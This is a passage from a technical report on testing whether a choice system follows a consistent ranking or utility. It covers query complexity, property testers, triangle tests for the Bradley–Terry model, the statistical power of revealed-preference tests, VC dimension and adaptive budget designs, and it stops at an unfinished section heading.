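Even simple questions about pairs take more queries to answer if the system may not follow a ranking. If a system ranks 21 options, 20 pair queries are enough to find the best one. If its pairwise choices may contain cycles, finding an option that beats all the others can take 36 queries, according to Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*. Finding the options with the most pairwise wins can require querying all 210 pairs. Suppose the options are arranged in a circle and each beats the next ten, so that all 21 tie with ten wins each. A tester who skips one pair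 can't rule out the opposite result for that pair, which would give one option 11 wins and make it the sole winner.

### Certifying that there are no violations

Suppose a tester has offered a system every menu except {d,h,m}, and the system has always followed one ranking, in which d is the highest of these three. If the system would pick h from the untested menu, it violates contraction consistency, because it picks d from {d,h}. The same argument applies to any other single untested menu except the menu of the two lowest-ranked options. Every larger menu that contains both of those options also contains something better, so either pick from the pair fits some ranking. Exact certification with 20 options therefore requires testing 1,048,554 menus, one fewer than the total.

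Choosing the menus at random does not help much. If one system follows a ranking everywhere and another differs from it on one menu, a random procedure can distinguish them only by offering that menu. To classify each system correctly at least two times in three, it must offer that menu with a probability of at least one third. This applies to each of the 1,048,554 menus, so the procedure needs at least 349,518 queries on average.

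Hatfield, Immorlica and Kominers (2012), in *Testing substitutability*, proved a similar result for choosers that may take several options at once. Substitutability means that such a chooser still takes an option it chose before when other options become unavailable, so it has the same form as contraction consistency. An exact test that can only query the choice function needs an expected number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of options. If the tester can read the chooser's preference list directly, the running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of options and the length of the list.

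### What is a property tester?

In the 1990s, computer scientists began to study systematically what a few queries can establish when an approximate answer is enough. In *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron study how to tell whether a function has a property or is ε-far from every function that has it. A choice function is ε-far from rationalizable if every ranking disagrees with it on at least a fraction ε of the menus. This fraction depends on how much weight each menu carries, and the usual convention is equal weights.

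In this field, a tester is a procedure that must accept any rule that has the property and reject any rule that is ε-far from having it, each with probability at least two thirds. For a rule that violates the property but is closer than ε, either answer is allowed. A tester has one-sided error if it always accepts rules that have the property, so a rejection proves a violation. The two-thirds threshold is arbitrary because repeating the test reduces the error. With one-sided error, for example, running the tester five times and rejecting if any run rejects cuts the maximum chance of missing an ε-far rule from one in three to one in 243.

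Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, describes when an approximate answer is useful. A rule that nearly has the property may be good enough, or the tester may expect rules to be either perfect or very bad. A quick approximate test can also screen out bad rules before a slower exact check.

Goldreich's simplest example is a long string of zeros and ones. Deciding whether the string has a majority of ones takes a number of queries proportional to its length. Telling a string with a majority of ones from one that is ε-far from having such a majority takes only about 1/ε² random queries, whatever the length. Without randomness, a method must read at least half the string, because if it reads less and finds only zeros, the rest could still hold enough ones for a majority. A fixed list of menus has the same weakness, since a system can follow a ranking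 on those menus and ignore it on all others.

Many testers repeat a small check that can reveal a violation, such as offering three pairs and looking for a cycle. If a share p of all possible checks would reveal one, then q independent random checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^q. The table gives the number of checks needed for a given chance of finding at least one violation.

| Share of checks that reveal a violation | For a 2/3 chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
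|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 110 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These figures do not depend on the total number of possible checks, so a tester can handle a huge rule. But the number of queries needed rises in inverse proportion to the share of checks that would reveal a violation. If only one menu in 1,048,555 would reveal a violation, random draws with repeats would need about 1.15 million queries for a two-thirds chance of finding it, more than offering every menu once.

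A system that passes approximate tests for two separate properties may still be far from having both. Goldreich proves that two properties can each be trivial to test while testing for both takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole object. The same construction works for menus. Let one property be "follows a ranking, or picks a from the full menu", and the other "follows a ranking, or picks b from the full menu". Every system is at most one menu away from each property, because changing its choice from the full menu is enough. But a system cannot pick both a and b from the full menu, so it has both properties only if it follows a ranking, and it can be far from doing that.

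### From a learner to a tester

A method for learning rules with a property can often serve as a tester for that property. *Property Testing* (Ron, 2008) gives the standard argument. The tester runs the learner on the unknown rule with the permitted error set to ε/2, and rejects if the learner fails to return a rule that has the property. Otherwise, it compares the returned rule with the unknown one on a fresh random sample of inputs, and accepts if they disagree on at most 3ε/4 of the sample.

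If the unknown rule has the property, the learner will probably return a rule that disagrees with the unknown rule on at most ε/2 of inputs, and the sample will probably show few enough disagreements to pass. If the unknown rule is ε-far from the property, every rule with the property, including any the learner returns, disagrees with it on at least ε of inputs, so the sample will probably show too many disagreements. With the constants in Ron's proof, the sample needs about 72/ε inputs, or 7,200 when ε is 0.01.

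The argument requires a "proper" learner, one whose output always has the property. The voter from the first section always picks the middle candidate. An improper learner, which may return any rule, could return "pick the middle one" and predict every vote, but this would not show that the voter follows a ranking. Goldreich notes that an improper learner can still be useful if the tester then works out whether the returned rule is close to one that has the property. This check needs no extra queries, but it may take a lot of computation.

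### A tester for menus

Elimination is a proper learner because it can output any ranking that starts with the removed options in the order they were removed. The derivation below, which is original to this report, turns elimination into a tester that needs far fewer queries than the general argument implies.

1. Run k rounds of elimination to get a list of k picks.
2. Draw m menus at random, with every menu of two or more options equally likely.
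3. On each drawn menu that contains at least one listed option, compare the system's pick with the earliest listed option on the menu. Reject if they differ.
4. Accept if there is no such difference.

A system that follows a ranking always passes because, as the first section showed, it picks the earliest listed option on any menu that contains a listed option. If a system doesn't pick that option from the drawn menu, then that menu and the elimination menu where it did pick it together prove a violation that anyone can verify.

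Now suppose the system is ε-far from rationalizable. Complete the list into a full ranking by adding the remaining options in any order. The system departs from this ranking, as from every other, on at least a share ε of menus. Some of these menus may contain none of the k listed options, in which case the tester cannot detect the departure. But such menus make up at most 1/2^k of the total. Each random menu therefore reveals a violation with probability at least ε − 1/2^k, and the tester misses every violation with probability at most

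(1 − ε + 1/2^k)^m.

With ε = 0.01 and k = 8, each random menu has at least a 0.0061 chance of revealing a violation, and 180 of them reduce the chance of finding none to one third. The whole test takes 188 queries. Since the number of options does not appear in the formula, 188 queries are enough for 20 options or for 1,000, where the number of possible menus has 302 digits. A longer list reduces the number of random menus needed, so with k = 13, 111 are enough, for a total of 124 queries. For a 99% chance of catching an ε-far system, the same list needs 464 random menus.

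In *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions*, Blais and Bommireddi found a similar gap between approximate and exact testing. A valuation assigns a number to every bundle of items, and it is submodular if an extra item adds no more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. For any fixed ε, a constant number of queries, regardless of the number of items, can distinguish submodular valuations from ones that are ε-far from submodular.

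### Violations on small menus

A random menu from 20 options contains about ten of them. Only 190 of the 1,048,555 menus are pairs, so a uniform draw produces a pair about once in 5,500 tries. A system could pick the best option from every menu of three or more but the worse option from every pair. Anyone who tested it only on pairs would infer the reverse of its ranking. Yet it would depart from a ranking on only 0.018% of menus and pass the 188-query test about 98 times in 100.

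The tester worked correctly, because this system is not 1%-far from rationalizable under equal weighting. A system could ignore its ranking on every menu of up to four options and still be within 0.6% of following it. Equal weighting is therefore a poor choice if people will mostly use the system to choose from short lists.

The definition of ε-far also works with other weightings. For example, the tester could first draw a menu size from 2 to 20, with each size equally likely, and then draw a menu of that size. Pairs would then carry one nineteenth of the weight. But a list of eight options would no longer be enough, because about 4% of menus would contain none of them, more than the 1% the tester is trying to detect.

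With 20 options, completing the list easily solves this. After 19 elimination queries, the tester has a prediction for every menu, and the bound no longer depends on how likely a menu is to contain a listed option. Another 110 menus, drawn with any weighting, give a two-thirds chance of rejecting a system that is 1%-far under that weighting. If the tester draws the menu size first, these 129 queries detect the system that gets every pair wrong more than 99% of the time. However, the number of queries now grows with the number of options, and completing a list of 1,000 takes 999.

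### Testing probabilities in threes

For a system that returns probabilities, a tester can check the pairs directly. The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's formula from the first section, restricted to pairs. If a(x) is the strength of option x, the probability of picking x over y is

p(x,y) = a(x) / (a(x) + a(y)).

*The Bradley-Terry condition is L₁-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) shows how to test whether a set of pairwise probabilities fits the Bradley-Terry model without estimating the items' strengths.

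Their test uses triangles, meaning sets of three options with the three probabilities between them. A triangle is balanced if

p(x,y) × p(y,z) × p(z,x) = p(x,z) × p(z,y) × p(y,x).

Suppose a system picks a over b two-thirds of the time and b over c two-thirds of the time. The odds are two to one in both cases, so the triangle formed by the three pairs is balanced only if the odds of a over c are four to one, a probability of 80%. If the system picks a over c 70% of the time instead, the triangle is unbalanced. Luce's IIA places no restriction on pairs alone, but a system with an unbalanced triangle must violate it once the tester offers all three options together, because no set of positive probabilities has ratios that match the odds in all three pairs.

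Georgakopoulos and Tyros's test draws random triangles and accepts if all of them are balanced. A system is ε-far if its probabilities would have to change by at least ε, on average over all pairs, to match even the closest Bradley–Terry model. When ε is 0.05, or 5 percentage points, the test needs 22 triangles, which contain at most 66 pairs, however many options there are. Its error is one-sided, meaning it never rejects a Bradley–Terry model, because every triangle in such a model is balanced.

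The proof that 22 triangles are enough shows how to repair a system that does not fit the model. The repair leaves all the probabilities involving one chosen option, r, unchanged. Every pair of other options forms exactly one triangle with r, so each pair's probability can be adjusted to balance that triangle without affecting any other triangle containing r. Once all the triangles containing r are balanced, the whole system fits the model, with strengths a(r) = 1 and a(y) = p(y,r)/p(r,y) for every other option y.

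The size of this repair depends on how unbalanced the triangles at the hub are. A triangle's discrepancy is the largest change in a single probability that could be needed to balance it. Averaged over all possible hubs, the repair's average change per pair is at most the average discrepancy of all triangles, so at least one hub requires no more change than that. If the system is ε-far from the model, every repair requires an average change of at least ε per pair, so the average discrepancy must be at least ε. No discrepancy exceeds 1, so at least a share ε of the triangles must be unbalanced. If 5% of triangles are unbalanced, a random sample of 22 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them.

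The proof assumes that the tester can read exact probabilities, which is a strong assumption even for a system that reports its own. Jev, the commercial model from the first section, gives probabilities in steps of 0.01. A system that fitted the model perfectly in the example above would then report 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80, and the two products would be 0.0898 and 0.0871. The tester would reject it because of rounding alone, so a practical version has to allow some imbalance. Georgakopoulos and Tyros partly support this by showing that if the two products differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε in every triangle at one hub, then some Bradley–Terry model matches every probability to within the same factor. For cases where the tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated choices, Makur and Singh (2024) design a statistical test in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*.

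### Cycles among definite choices

If the system gives a definite pick from each pair, a triple violates transitivity when its picks form a cycle. Checking triples is enough when the system has compared every pair, because any longer cycle then includes three options that form a cycle themselves. If 5% of triples are cyclic, 22 random triples will include a cyclic one with a probability of at least two thirds. If the system picked at random from each pair, a quarter of its triples would be cyclic on average, so four random triples would usually be enough to find one.

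The minimum number of cyclic triples in a system that is far from transitive is harder to determine. The hub repair no longer works, because if r beats x, y and z, no triple containing r is cyclic, but x, y and z may still form a cycle. Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, therefore repair the choices in stages. They find an option that belongs to few cyclic triples and has a reasonable number of options both above and below it. They then reverse every choice in which an option from the lower group beats one from the upper group, and repeat the process within each group until the groups are small.

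This shows that the share of cyclic triples is at least a constant times the square of the share of pairs that need reversing. An example by Fox and Sudakov shows that the square is unavoidable. It divides the options into blocks, with every option in an earlier block beating every option in a later one. Each block contains three equal groups that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. With ten large blocks, making the choices transitive requires reversing about 2.2% of the pairs, but only about 0.22% of the triples are cyclic. Testing 494 random triples gives a two-thirds chance of finding a cyclic one. If pairwise probabilities were equally far from a Bradley–Terry model, 49 triangles would be enough.

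The guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. Fox and Sudakov's proof, whose constant they did not try to optimize, ensures only that one triple in 194,400 is cyclic when 5% of pairs need reversing. With 20 options there are only 1,140 triples, so it makes more sense to offer all 190 pairs and check them exactly. With more options, it helps to concentrate the queries on a small subset. Testing 22 separate triples takes up to 66 queries, which is enough to compare 12 options with each other. In the ten-block example, 22 random triples reveal a cycle about 5% of the time, while comparing 12 random options with each other reveals one about 29% of the time.

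The share of cyclic triples also gives a lower bound on the share of pairs that must be reversed before the choices fit a ranking. Each pair belongs to a limited number of triples, so reversing it can remove at most that many cycles. If 5% of triples are cyclic, at least 1.7% of pairs need reversing.

### Records with missing pairs

All these results for triples assume that the tester can ask about any pair. A log of past comparisons may cover only some pairs, and it can then contain a cycle of four or more options without a cycle of three. Even for cycles of three alone, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues (2017), in *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments*, note that the share of cyclic triples is no longer bounded below by any fixed power of the share of comparisons that need changing. Georgakopoulos and Tyros leave open whether their condition can still be tested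 with few questions when some pairs are missing.

The hardest case is a sparse record, in which each option appears in only a few comparisons and the tester can only look up those comparisons. According to *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity* (2026), no known method can test such records for cycles using a number of queries that grows more slowly than the number of options. A tester who still has access to the system can avoid this problem by having it make the missing comparisons.

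## How many observations make a passed test informative?

A passed test is evidence of consistency only if an inconsistent system would probably have failed it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who makes ten grocery trips, each at different prices, without violating GARP. Ten trips may be too few to expose an inconsistent shopper, just as a student who guesses may pass a ten-question exam.

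With a complete record of menu choices, the chance of passing by luck falls quickly as options are added. As the first section showed, a system that picks uniformly at random passes one time in four with three options and one time in 864 with four. With five options, only 120 of about 310 billion possible choice functions match a ranking, so the chance is about one in 2.6 billion.

Complete records can refute even theories much looser than a single ranking. In *Bounded rationality is rare*, Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) study models that relax the ranking requirement. They prove that, for most of these models, the share of choice functions that fit goes to zero as the number of options grows, and they estimate that the share is already small for small sets. The proof uses the fact that a model that explains all of a system's choices also explains its choices within any subset of the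 options. For example, twelve options can be split into four separate groups of three. A random system's choices within one group fit a ranking with probability 1/4, so they fit in all four groups with probability 1/256. A looser model is more likely to fit each group, but its chance of fitting every group still shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows.

When a record is far from complete, as most are, the overlap between menus matters as much as their number. If a tester offers ten pairs of options and no option appears in more than one pair, every possible set of answers fits a ranking. If the ten pairs are all the possible pairs of five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit a ranking, so a system that chooses at random passes about 12% of the time.

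### Power against random choice

The power of a test is the chance that it rejects a system that violates the axiom. Power depends on how the system violates the axiom, so a tester must describe an inconsistent system before calculating it. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random along their budget lines. Bronars (1987) used these consumers as a benchmark in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. The tester simulates many of them on the budgets from the real test and counts how many fail the test.

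The two budgets in the earlier worked example require no simulation. The system has 10 to spend, first at prices (1,2) and then at prices (2,1). Its purchases violate GARP if it spends less than a third of its money on the cheaper good both times. A random buyer does so with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the test has a power of 11%.

Repeating the same two budgets increases the test's power to detect random choice. If the system makes k random purchases at each price list, it fails when at least one purchase at each list falls in the bad third, which has probability (1 − (2/3)^k)². Also accepting any record with a CCEI of at least 0.8 shrinks the bad third to a fifth and considerably reduces that power.

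| Total purchases | Power if the record must satisfy GARP | Power if a CCEI of 0.8 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 4% |
| 6 | 50% | 24% |
| 10 | 75% | 45% |
| 20 | 97% | 80% |

The exact probability is harder to work out when there are many different budgets, but *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (Aizcorbe, 1991) gives fairly simple formulas for a lower bound on it.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observed systems that pass, minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. A theory that allows almost everything scores close to zero even if nobody violates it. Beatty and Crawford applied this idea to revealed-preference tests in 2011. In the two-purchase test, 8/9 of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP. If 95% of real buyers passed, the score would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06, so the high pass rate would be very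 weak evidence for utility maximization. When every point on the budget line counts equally, the share subtracted is the pass rate of Bronars's random buyer, so the two measures contain the same information about the test.

### The choice of alternative

Few real systems choose uniformly at random, and the test's power against other kinds of inconsistency can be very different. With the two budgets above, the test catches a buyer that chooses at random along the whole budget line 11% of the time. If a buyer always spends more than two-thirds of its money on the more expensive good, the test catches it every time. If a buyer spends a random share between 40% and 60% on each good, its purchases never violate GARP at these prices, however many it makes. They might at prices that differ less. The test's power therefore depends on which kind of buyer it is meant to detect. Gauthier and colleagues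 quote an earlier review by Adams and Crawford, which found "no obvious benchmark" among the many alternatives to rational choice.

Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh suggested two ways round this in 2013. One is to draw the simulated choices from those of real participants, so that the alternative at least resembles actual behaviour. The other applies to records that pass and needs no alternative. The tester enlarges the budgets until a violation appears and reports how much they had to grow. A small figure means that the record came close to failing, so the test was sensitive. In the passing version of the worked example, each purchase cost 8 and the other bundle would have cost 10, so the budgets would have to grow by more than 25% before a violation appeared.

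Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly. The data must provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis in favour of approximate utility maximization. They represent random behaviour by permuting the data instead of drawing points from the budget line. By the same logic, ten purchases without a violation would not be convincing evidence against the simpler random buyer above, who would pass a quarter of the time. Twenty would be enough at the usual 5% level. Starting from random choice seems the right default for a tester who wants to claim that a system is consistent, although rejecting it does not rule out more orderly kinds of inconsistency.

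### Questions that can never refute a theory

A different approach asks whether any answers could have refuted the theory, which avoids having to specify an alternative. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a theorist who wants her theory to pass and a journal editor who suspects her of choosing easy questions. She cannot change the answers, but she can design a questionnaire that the theory will pass whatever the answers are. The editor can guard against this by requiring enough questions. A theory's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of questions for which such a questionnaire exists. With any more questions, some set of answers would contradict the theory.

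For rankings of N options and questions about pairs, the VC dimension is N − 1, a result that Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits to Kalai. With 20 options, 19 pairs can link all the options without forming a loop, and any answers about those pairs fit some ranking. Any 20 different pairs contain a loop, and if the answers all run the same way round it, they form a cycle, which no ranking fits.

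A looser theory can fit every possible set of answers to a larger number of questions. Salant considers a committee of three members, each with a ranking, that chooses between each pair of options by majority vote. The same theory describes one person who ranks the options by three criteria and chooses the option that most of them favor. Its VC dimension is at least 3(N − 2) for N options, so with 20 options there is a set of 54 pair questions that cannot refute the theory, whatever the answers.

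When the number of observations exceeds the VC dimension, a refutation is possible but may still be extremely unlikely. Suppose the 20 pairs form a single loop through all 20 options. Only two of the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers violate transitivity, so a system that answers at random would pass 99.9998% of the time. If the tester offered all 21 pairs from just seven of the options, a random system would pass about 0.24% of the time. A suspicious reader should therefore treat the VC dimension as a minimum and also ask how likely a random system was to fail.

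If the supply of options is unlimited and the theory requires only a complete and transitive ranking, the VC dimension is infinite. Each question can then offer two new options, so that no answer conflicts with another.

Basu and Echenique's main results concern choices between uncertain prospects, each of which pays a specified amount in each possible state of the world. They compare three theories, assuming in each that the system values money in proportion to its amount.

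- Under expected utility, the system assigns a probability to every state and picks the prospect with the higher average payoff.
- Under Choquet expected utility, it assigns a weight to every event, meaning every set of states, but the weights need not add up as probabilities do. The weights of rain and no rain may sum to less than 1.
- Under max–min expected utility, it has a whole set of probability distributions and judges each prospect by its worst average payoff.

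Economists introduced the two looser theories because people often prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in ways that no single set of probabilities can explain. This flexibility also makes the theories harder to refute.

| Theory | Largest irrefutable questionnaire, 10 states | Largest irrefutable questionnaire, 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No more than 10 questions | No more than 20 |
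| Choquet expected utility | Between 252 and 1,025 | Between 184,756 and 1,048,577 |
| Max–min expected utility | No limit | No limit |

The lower figures for Choquet expected utility come from bets on events that contain exactly half the states. With ten states, there are 252 such events. None of them contains another, so under the theory the system can weight each one separately. If the tester asks whether the system prefers a bet on each event to a fixed sum, any combination of answers will fit the theory.

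With three states, max–min can fit any number of independent answers, so its VC dimension has no limit. Every probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and the system's set of distributions could be a disc inside it. Questions can be chosen so that each depends on a different point on the disc's edge. Slicing a sliver off the edge at one of these points removes the worst cases for one prospect, which can change the answer to that question without affecting the others. The edge has room for any number of separate slivers. With only two states, the set is an interval and the VC dimension is 2.

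These results depend on how much the theory leaves open. If the theories also place no restriction on how the system values money, all three become harder to refute. Max–min becomes refutable if the theorist limits how many corners the set of distributions may have. Counting parameters is not enough to tell whether a theory is refutable, since some one-parameter theories have infinite VC dimension. Basu and Echenique also note that the problem is less serious when the reader knows how the tester chose the questions, because the VC dimension covers the worst possible choice of questions.

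### Learning from random menus

The VC dimension also determines how many observations a tester needs to predict new choices. A theory is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense if, after a large enough random sample, a rule that fits both the theory and the sample will probably make few mistakes on new questions drawn in the same way. A theory of preference over pairs is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of observations needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and in inverse proportion to the permitted error.

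The number of random menus needed to predict the choices of a function that follows a ranking is proportional to the number of options. Kalai also proved that this number grows at least as fast for every other class of choice functions that treats all options alike.

A similar argument shows what a pass is worth when the tester has a random sample of menus. Suppose the system disagrees with every ranking on at least a share ε of menus. Any particular ranking then fits all m sampled picks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are 20! ways to rank 20 options, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most

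20! × (1 − ε)^m.

With ε at 1%, this falls below one third at 4,322 menus and below 1% at 4,671. A tester who starts with 13 rounds of elimination needs only 111 random menus for the first guarantee and 464 for the second, or 124 and 477 queries in total. The purely random sample needs many more because it must rule out all 2.4 × 10^18 rankings at once, while elimination settles on a single list before the random checks begin. Reducing the chance of error from 33% to 1% accounts for only 349 of the 4,671 menus in the purely random sample.

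### A guarantee for budget choices

This argument fails for budget choices because there are infinitely many utility functions to count. Gauthier and colleagues replace the count with an assumption that the system's demand function, which gives the bundle it buys at each combination of prices and income, is smooth. Specifically, they assume there is a number L such that if prices and income move by a distance d, the bundle moves by at most L × d. This assumption, called a Lipschitz condition, rules out sudden jumps and applies to both consistent and inconsistent systems.

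The tester draws n combinations of prices and income independently from some distribution and records the purchases. The gap between two demand functions is the average distance between their bundles under the same distribution. The theorem states that for every gap ε and every error probability δ, there is a sample size n(ε,δ) with two properties:

- If the system maximizes a utility function, the test never rejects it, so its size is zero.
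- If every smooth, utility-maximizing demand function is more than ε away from the system's, the test rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ.

The tester can fix any two of the three quantities and solve for the third. Before an experiment, it is useful to solve for the sample size, and afterwards for the smallest departure that the tester could reliably have detected from the data.

The proof relies on the fact that, once the sample is large enough, every smooth demand function that fits the recorded purchases is probably within ε of the system's own. The system's demand function is more than ε away from every utility-maximizing one, so in that case none of them fits and the test rejects.

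Gauthier and colleagues equate this test with the Afriat inequalities. But a record can also satisfy those inequalities when only a less smooth demand function could explain it, so the ordinary GARP check may need more data than the theorem implies.

For k goods, a sufficient sample size is of the order of

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(k+1) + ln(1/δ)].

The exponent k + 1 comes from the k prices and one income that the tester has to explore. From one purchase, the tester can infer, to within ε, what the system buys at any prices and income within a distance of ε/L. Covering the whole range takes about (L/ε)^(k+1) neighbourhoods of that size. If L/ε is 10, each extra good multiplies the bound by ten. Ignoring logarithms, halving the departure to be detected multiplies the bound by 32 with two goods, by 128 with four and by 8,192 with ten. The error probability δ appears only in a separate term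 that does not grow with the number of goods, so raising confidence again takes few extra observations.

A tester can't use the formula alone to work out how many purchases to collect, because it leaves out a constant factor and requires knowing L. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems mainly establish what finite data can show, and that L and the distribution of prices may be hard to determine in practice. A finite record of purchases can show that L is at least a certain size, but not that it is no larger. Some consistent systems have no L, such as a buyer that spends everything on the cheaper of two goods and so switches completely when their prices cross. Earlier work showed that a tester who draws prices uniformly doesn't need to know L, but it gave no procedure for computing the constants.

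### Simulated power with four goods

Gauthier and colleagues also used simulations to find how much data the tests need in less extreme cases. They started with 500 buyers who each spend fixed shares of their income on four goods. Such buyers maximize utility and also satisfy three stricter theories. They then added a deviation that kept spending within the budget but broke Slutsky symmetry, a condition that smooth utility maximization must meet. Under this condition, if the buyer is compensated for lost purchasing power, a rise in the price of one good affects demand for a second exactly as a rise in the price of the second affects demand for the first. For each size of deviation, they found the smallest sample at which a test rejected at least 90% of the buyers.

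The table gives approximate sample sizes, calculated from curves fitted to the paper's results. A deviation of 1 means a total asymmetry of 1 on the paper's scale, which differs from the ε in the theorem.

| Theory under test | Deviation 0.05 | Deviation 0.1 | Deviation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 55 | 40 | 29 |
| Weak separability | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Homotheticity (doubling income doubles every purchase) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
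| Expected utility | 12 | 8 | 5 |

Testing for utility maximization requires about five times as many observations as testing for expected utility. These samples are also far smaller than the theorem's bound might suggest. In the simulations, halving the deviation raises the required sample size for utility maximization by a factor of about 1.4. The worst-case bound would allow a factor of 64, even after accounting for the fact that these buyers respond only to prices relative to income. The bound covers every smooth departure from rationality, including those confined to a small range of prices, whereas the simulated deviation affects purchases at all prices. The simulated prices also varied more than prices usually do in real data, which made violations easier to find. Adding random measurement error to the purchases left the pattern much the same.

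Pass rates for different theories are therefore not directly comparable. Economists have long observed that people rarely fail GARP badly but often violate expected utility. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that part of this contrast may come from the tests, since GARP tends to miss small deviations while expected-utility tests detect even negligible ones. In their simulations with a deviation of 0.1, 20 purchases would be more than enough for the expected-utility test, but the GARP test would require 40. A buyer who failed the expected-utility test and passed GARP on 20 purchases might have departed from both theories by the same small amount.

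## Which questions should be put to the system?

A query can reveal a violation only if earlier answers limit what a consistent system could pick. Suppose a system has picked a over b and b over c. Every ranking that fits these answers puts a above c, so offering {a,c} tests transitivity. Offering {d,e} tests nothing, because either answer fits some ranking. An efficient sorting method asks only about pairs whose order it cannot yet infer, so its record can never contain a cycle. A tester instead has to ask questions where a consistent system's answer is already at least partly known.

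### Matched menus and closing pairs

To test contraction consistency, the tester needs a menu and a smaller version of it that still contains the option the system picked from the larger one. The two menus need to differ by only one option. Suppose a system picks option *a* from a large menu but not from a smaller one that still contains *a*. If the tester removes the extra options one at a time, the system must stop picking *a* at some step, and its picks just before and after that step violate the axiom. A one-option difference also shows which option's removal caused the change.

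If the tester adds c to {a,b} and the system picks c, contraction consistency doesn't restrict the system's choice between a and b. The tester should therefore add an option that the system will rarely pick but that might still affect how it compares a and b, like the inferior camera in the first section, which received only 2% of the answers.

To test transitivity, a tester needs to offer the third pair in a triple only if the first two answers form a chain, such as a over b and b over c. If b loses to both a and c, no answer to {a,c} can complete a cycle. Skipping the third query when there is no chain therefore misses no cycles. A system that answers at random produces a chain half the time, so testing it this way takes an average of 2.5 queries per triple instead of three.

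### Budgets that cross

With budgets, the equivalent requirement is that the budget lines cross. Suppose a system has 10 to spend at prices (1,1) and then 30 to spend at prices (1,2). Anything it buys the first time would cost at most 20 at the second prices, so the second purchase is always revealed preferred to the first. Anything it buys the second time would cost at least 15 at the first prices, which is more than the 10 it had. The first purchase therefore can't be revealed preferred to the second, and GARP holds whatever the system buys.

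If the second budget is 15, the lines cross at (5,5). The record now violates GARP if the system buys more than 5 units of the first good the first time and more than 5 of the second good the second time. A buyer that chooses at random along each line does this with probability 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. No fixed second budget gives a much higher probability at these prices, but a tester who sets the second budget after seeing the first purchase can more than double that probability.

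| Second budget | Chance that a random buyer violates GARP |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 | 0% |
| Drawn at random between 10 and 30 | 6% |
| Fixed at 15 | 17% |
| Set to what the first purchase would cost at the new prices | 39% |

### The sequential maximum power path

The last row of the table is the shortest case of a design by Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*. They were studying British household spending, where incomes often grew so much faster than relative prices changed that budget lines seldom crossed. Their sequential maximum power path works as follows:

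1. Put the price lists in a fixed order and choose the first budget.
2. Record the purchase.
3. Work out what that purchase would cost at the next prices, and make this the next budget.
4. Repeat to the end of the list, then check the whole record for GARP violations.

Suppose a system with 10 to spend at prices (1,1) buys (6,4). The next question uses prices (1,2) and a budget of 14, just enough to buy (6,4) again. If the system now buys (2,6), which would have cost only 8 at the first prices, its choices violate GARP. If it buys (8,3) instead, there is no violation yet, and the third question uses prices (2,1) and a budget of 19, the cost of (8,3) at those prices.

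Each new budget is just large enough to buy the previous purchase at the new prices, so the new purchase is revealed to be at least as good. With a larger budget, less of the new budget line would lie inside the earlier budgets, where violations occur. Blundell and colleagues prove that if any sequence of budgets with the same starting purchase and the same chain of revealed preferences leads to a violation, this sequence does too. The proof assumes that the system never buys less of a good when it has more to spend.

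The guarantee covers one order of the price lists and one starting purchase. A different order or a larger starting budget may expose a violation that this path misses, so Blundell and colleagues repeated the test from several spending levels.

In their simulations, the price path's power to detect inconsistency depended heavily on the kind of inconsistency. With 22 goods and 20 years of British prices, all 10,000 simulated random buyers violated GARP. When they added noise equal to 1% of the variance in the real data to a consistent buyer's spending, 87% of records violated it. But a buyer that adjusted slowly to new prices violated it only if it moved less than 26% of the way to its ideal purchase each year.

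Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, found almost the opposite for random buyers. With 20 goods, 20 purchases and prices that varied as much as those in American grocery data, 99.96% of random buyers passed on the same kind of path. Ordinary random budgets detected slightly more of them, with 99% passing. With ten goods, 97% passed on the path and 77% on ordinary random budgets. The prices probably explain the conflict. An extreme price list can make the previous bundle very expensive or very cheap, which moves the next budget so far out or in that it hardly crosses the others. The path therefore suits price lists that differ only moderately.

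Crawford and Tian also prove that, under mild conditions on prices and with a fixed number of purchases, the share of random buyers who pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. With ten purchases at their benchmark prices, more than 90% pass once there are nine goods. A tester who can choose the number of goods should keep it small.

The path also makes the CCEI misleading, because each budget exactly equals the cost of the previous bundle, a tie that the CCEI does not count. In the example, the purchases (6,4) and (2,6) violate GARP but have a CCEI of 1, as would any violation on a path of two purchases. The money pump index, which counts ties, is 8% here.

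### Random, fixed or adaptive?

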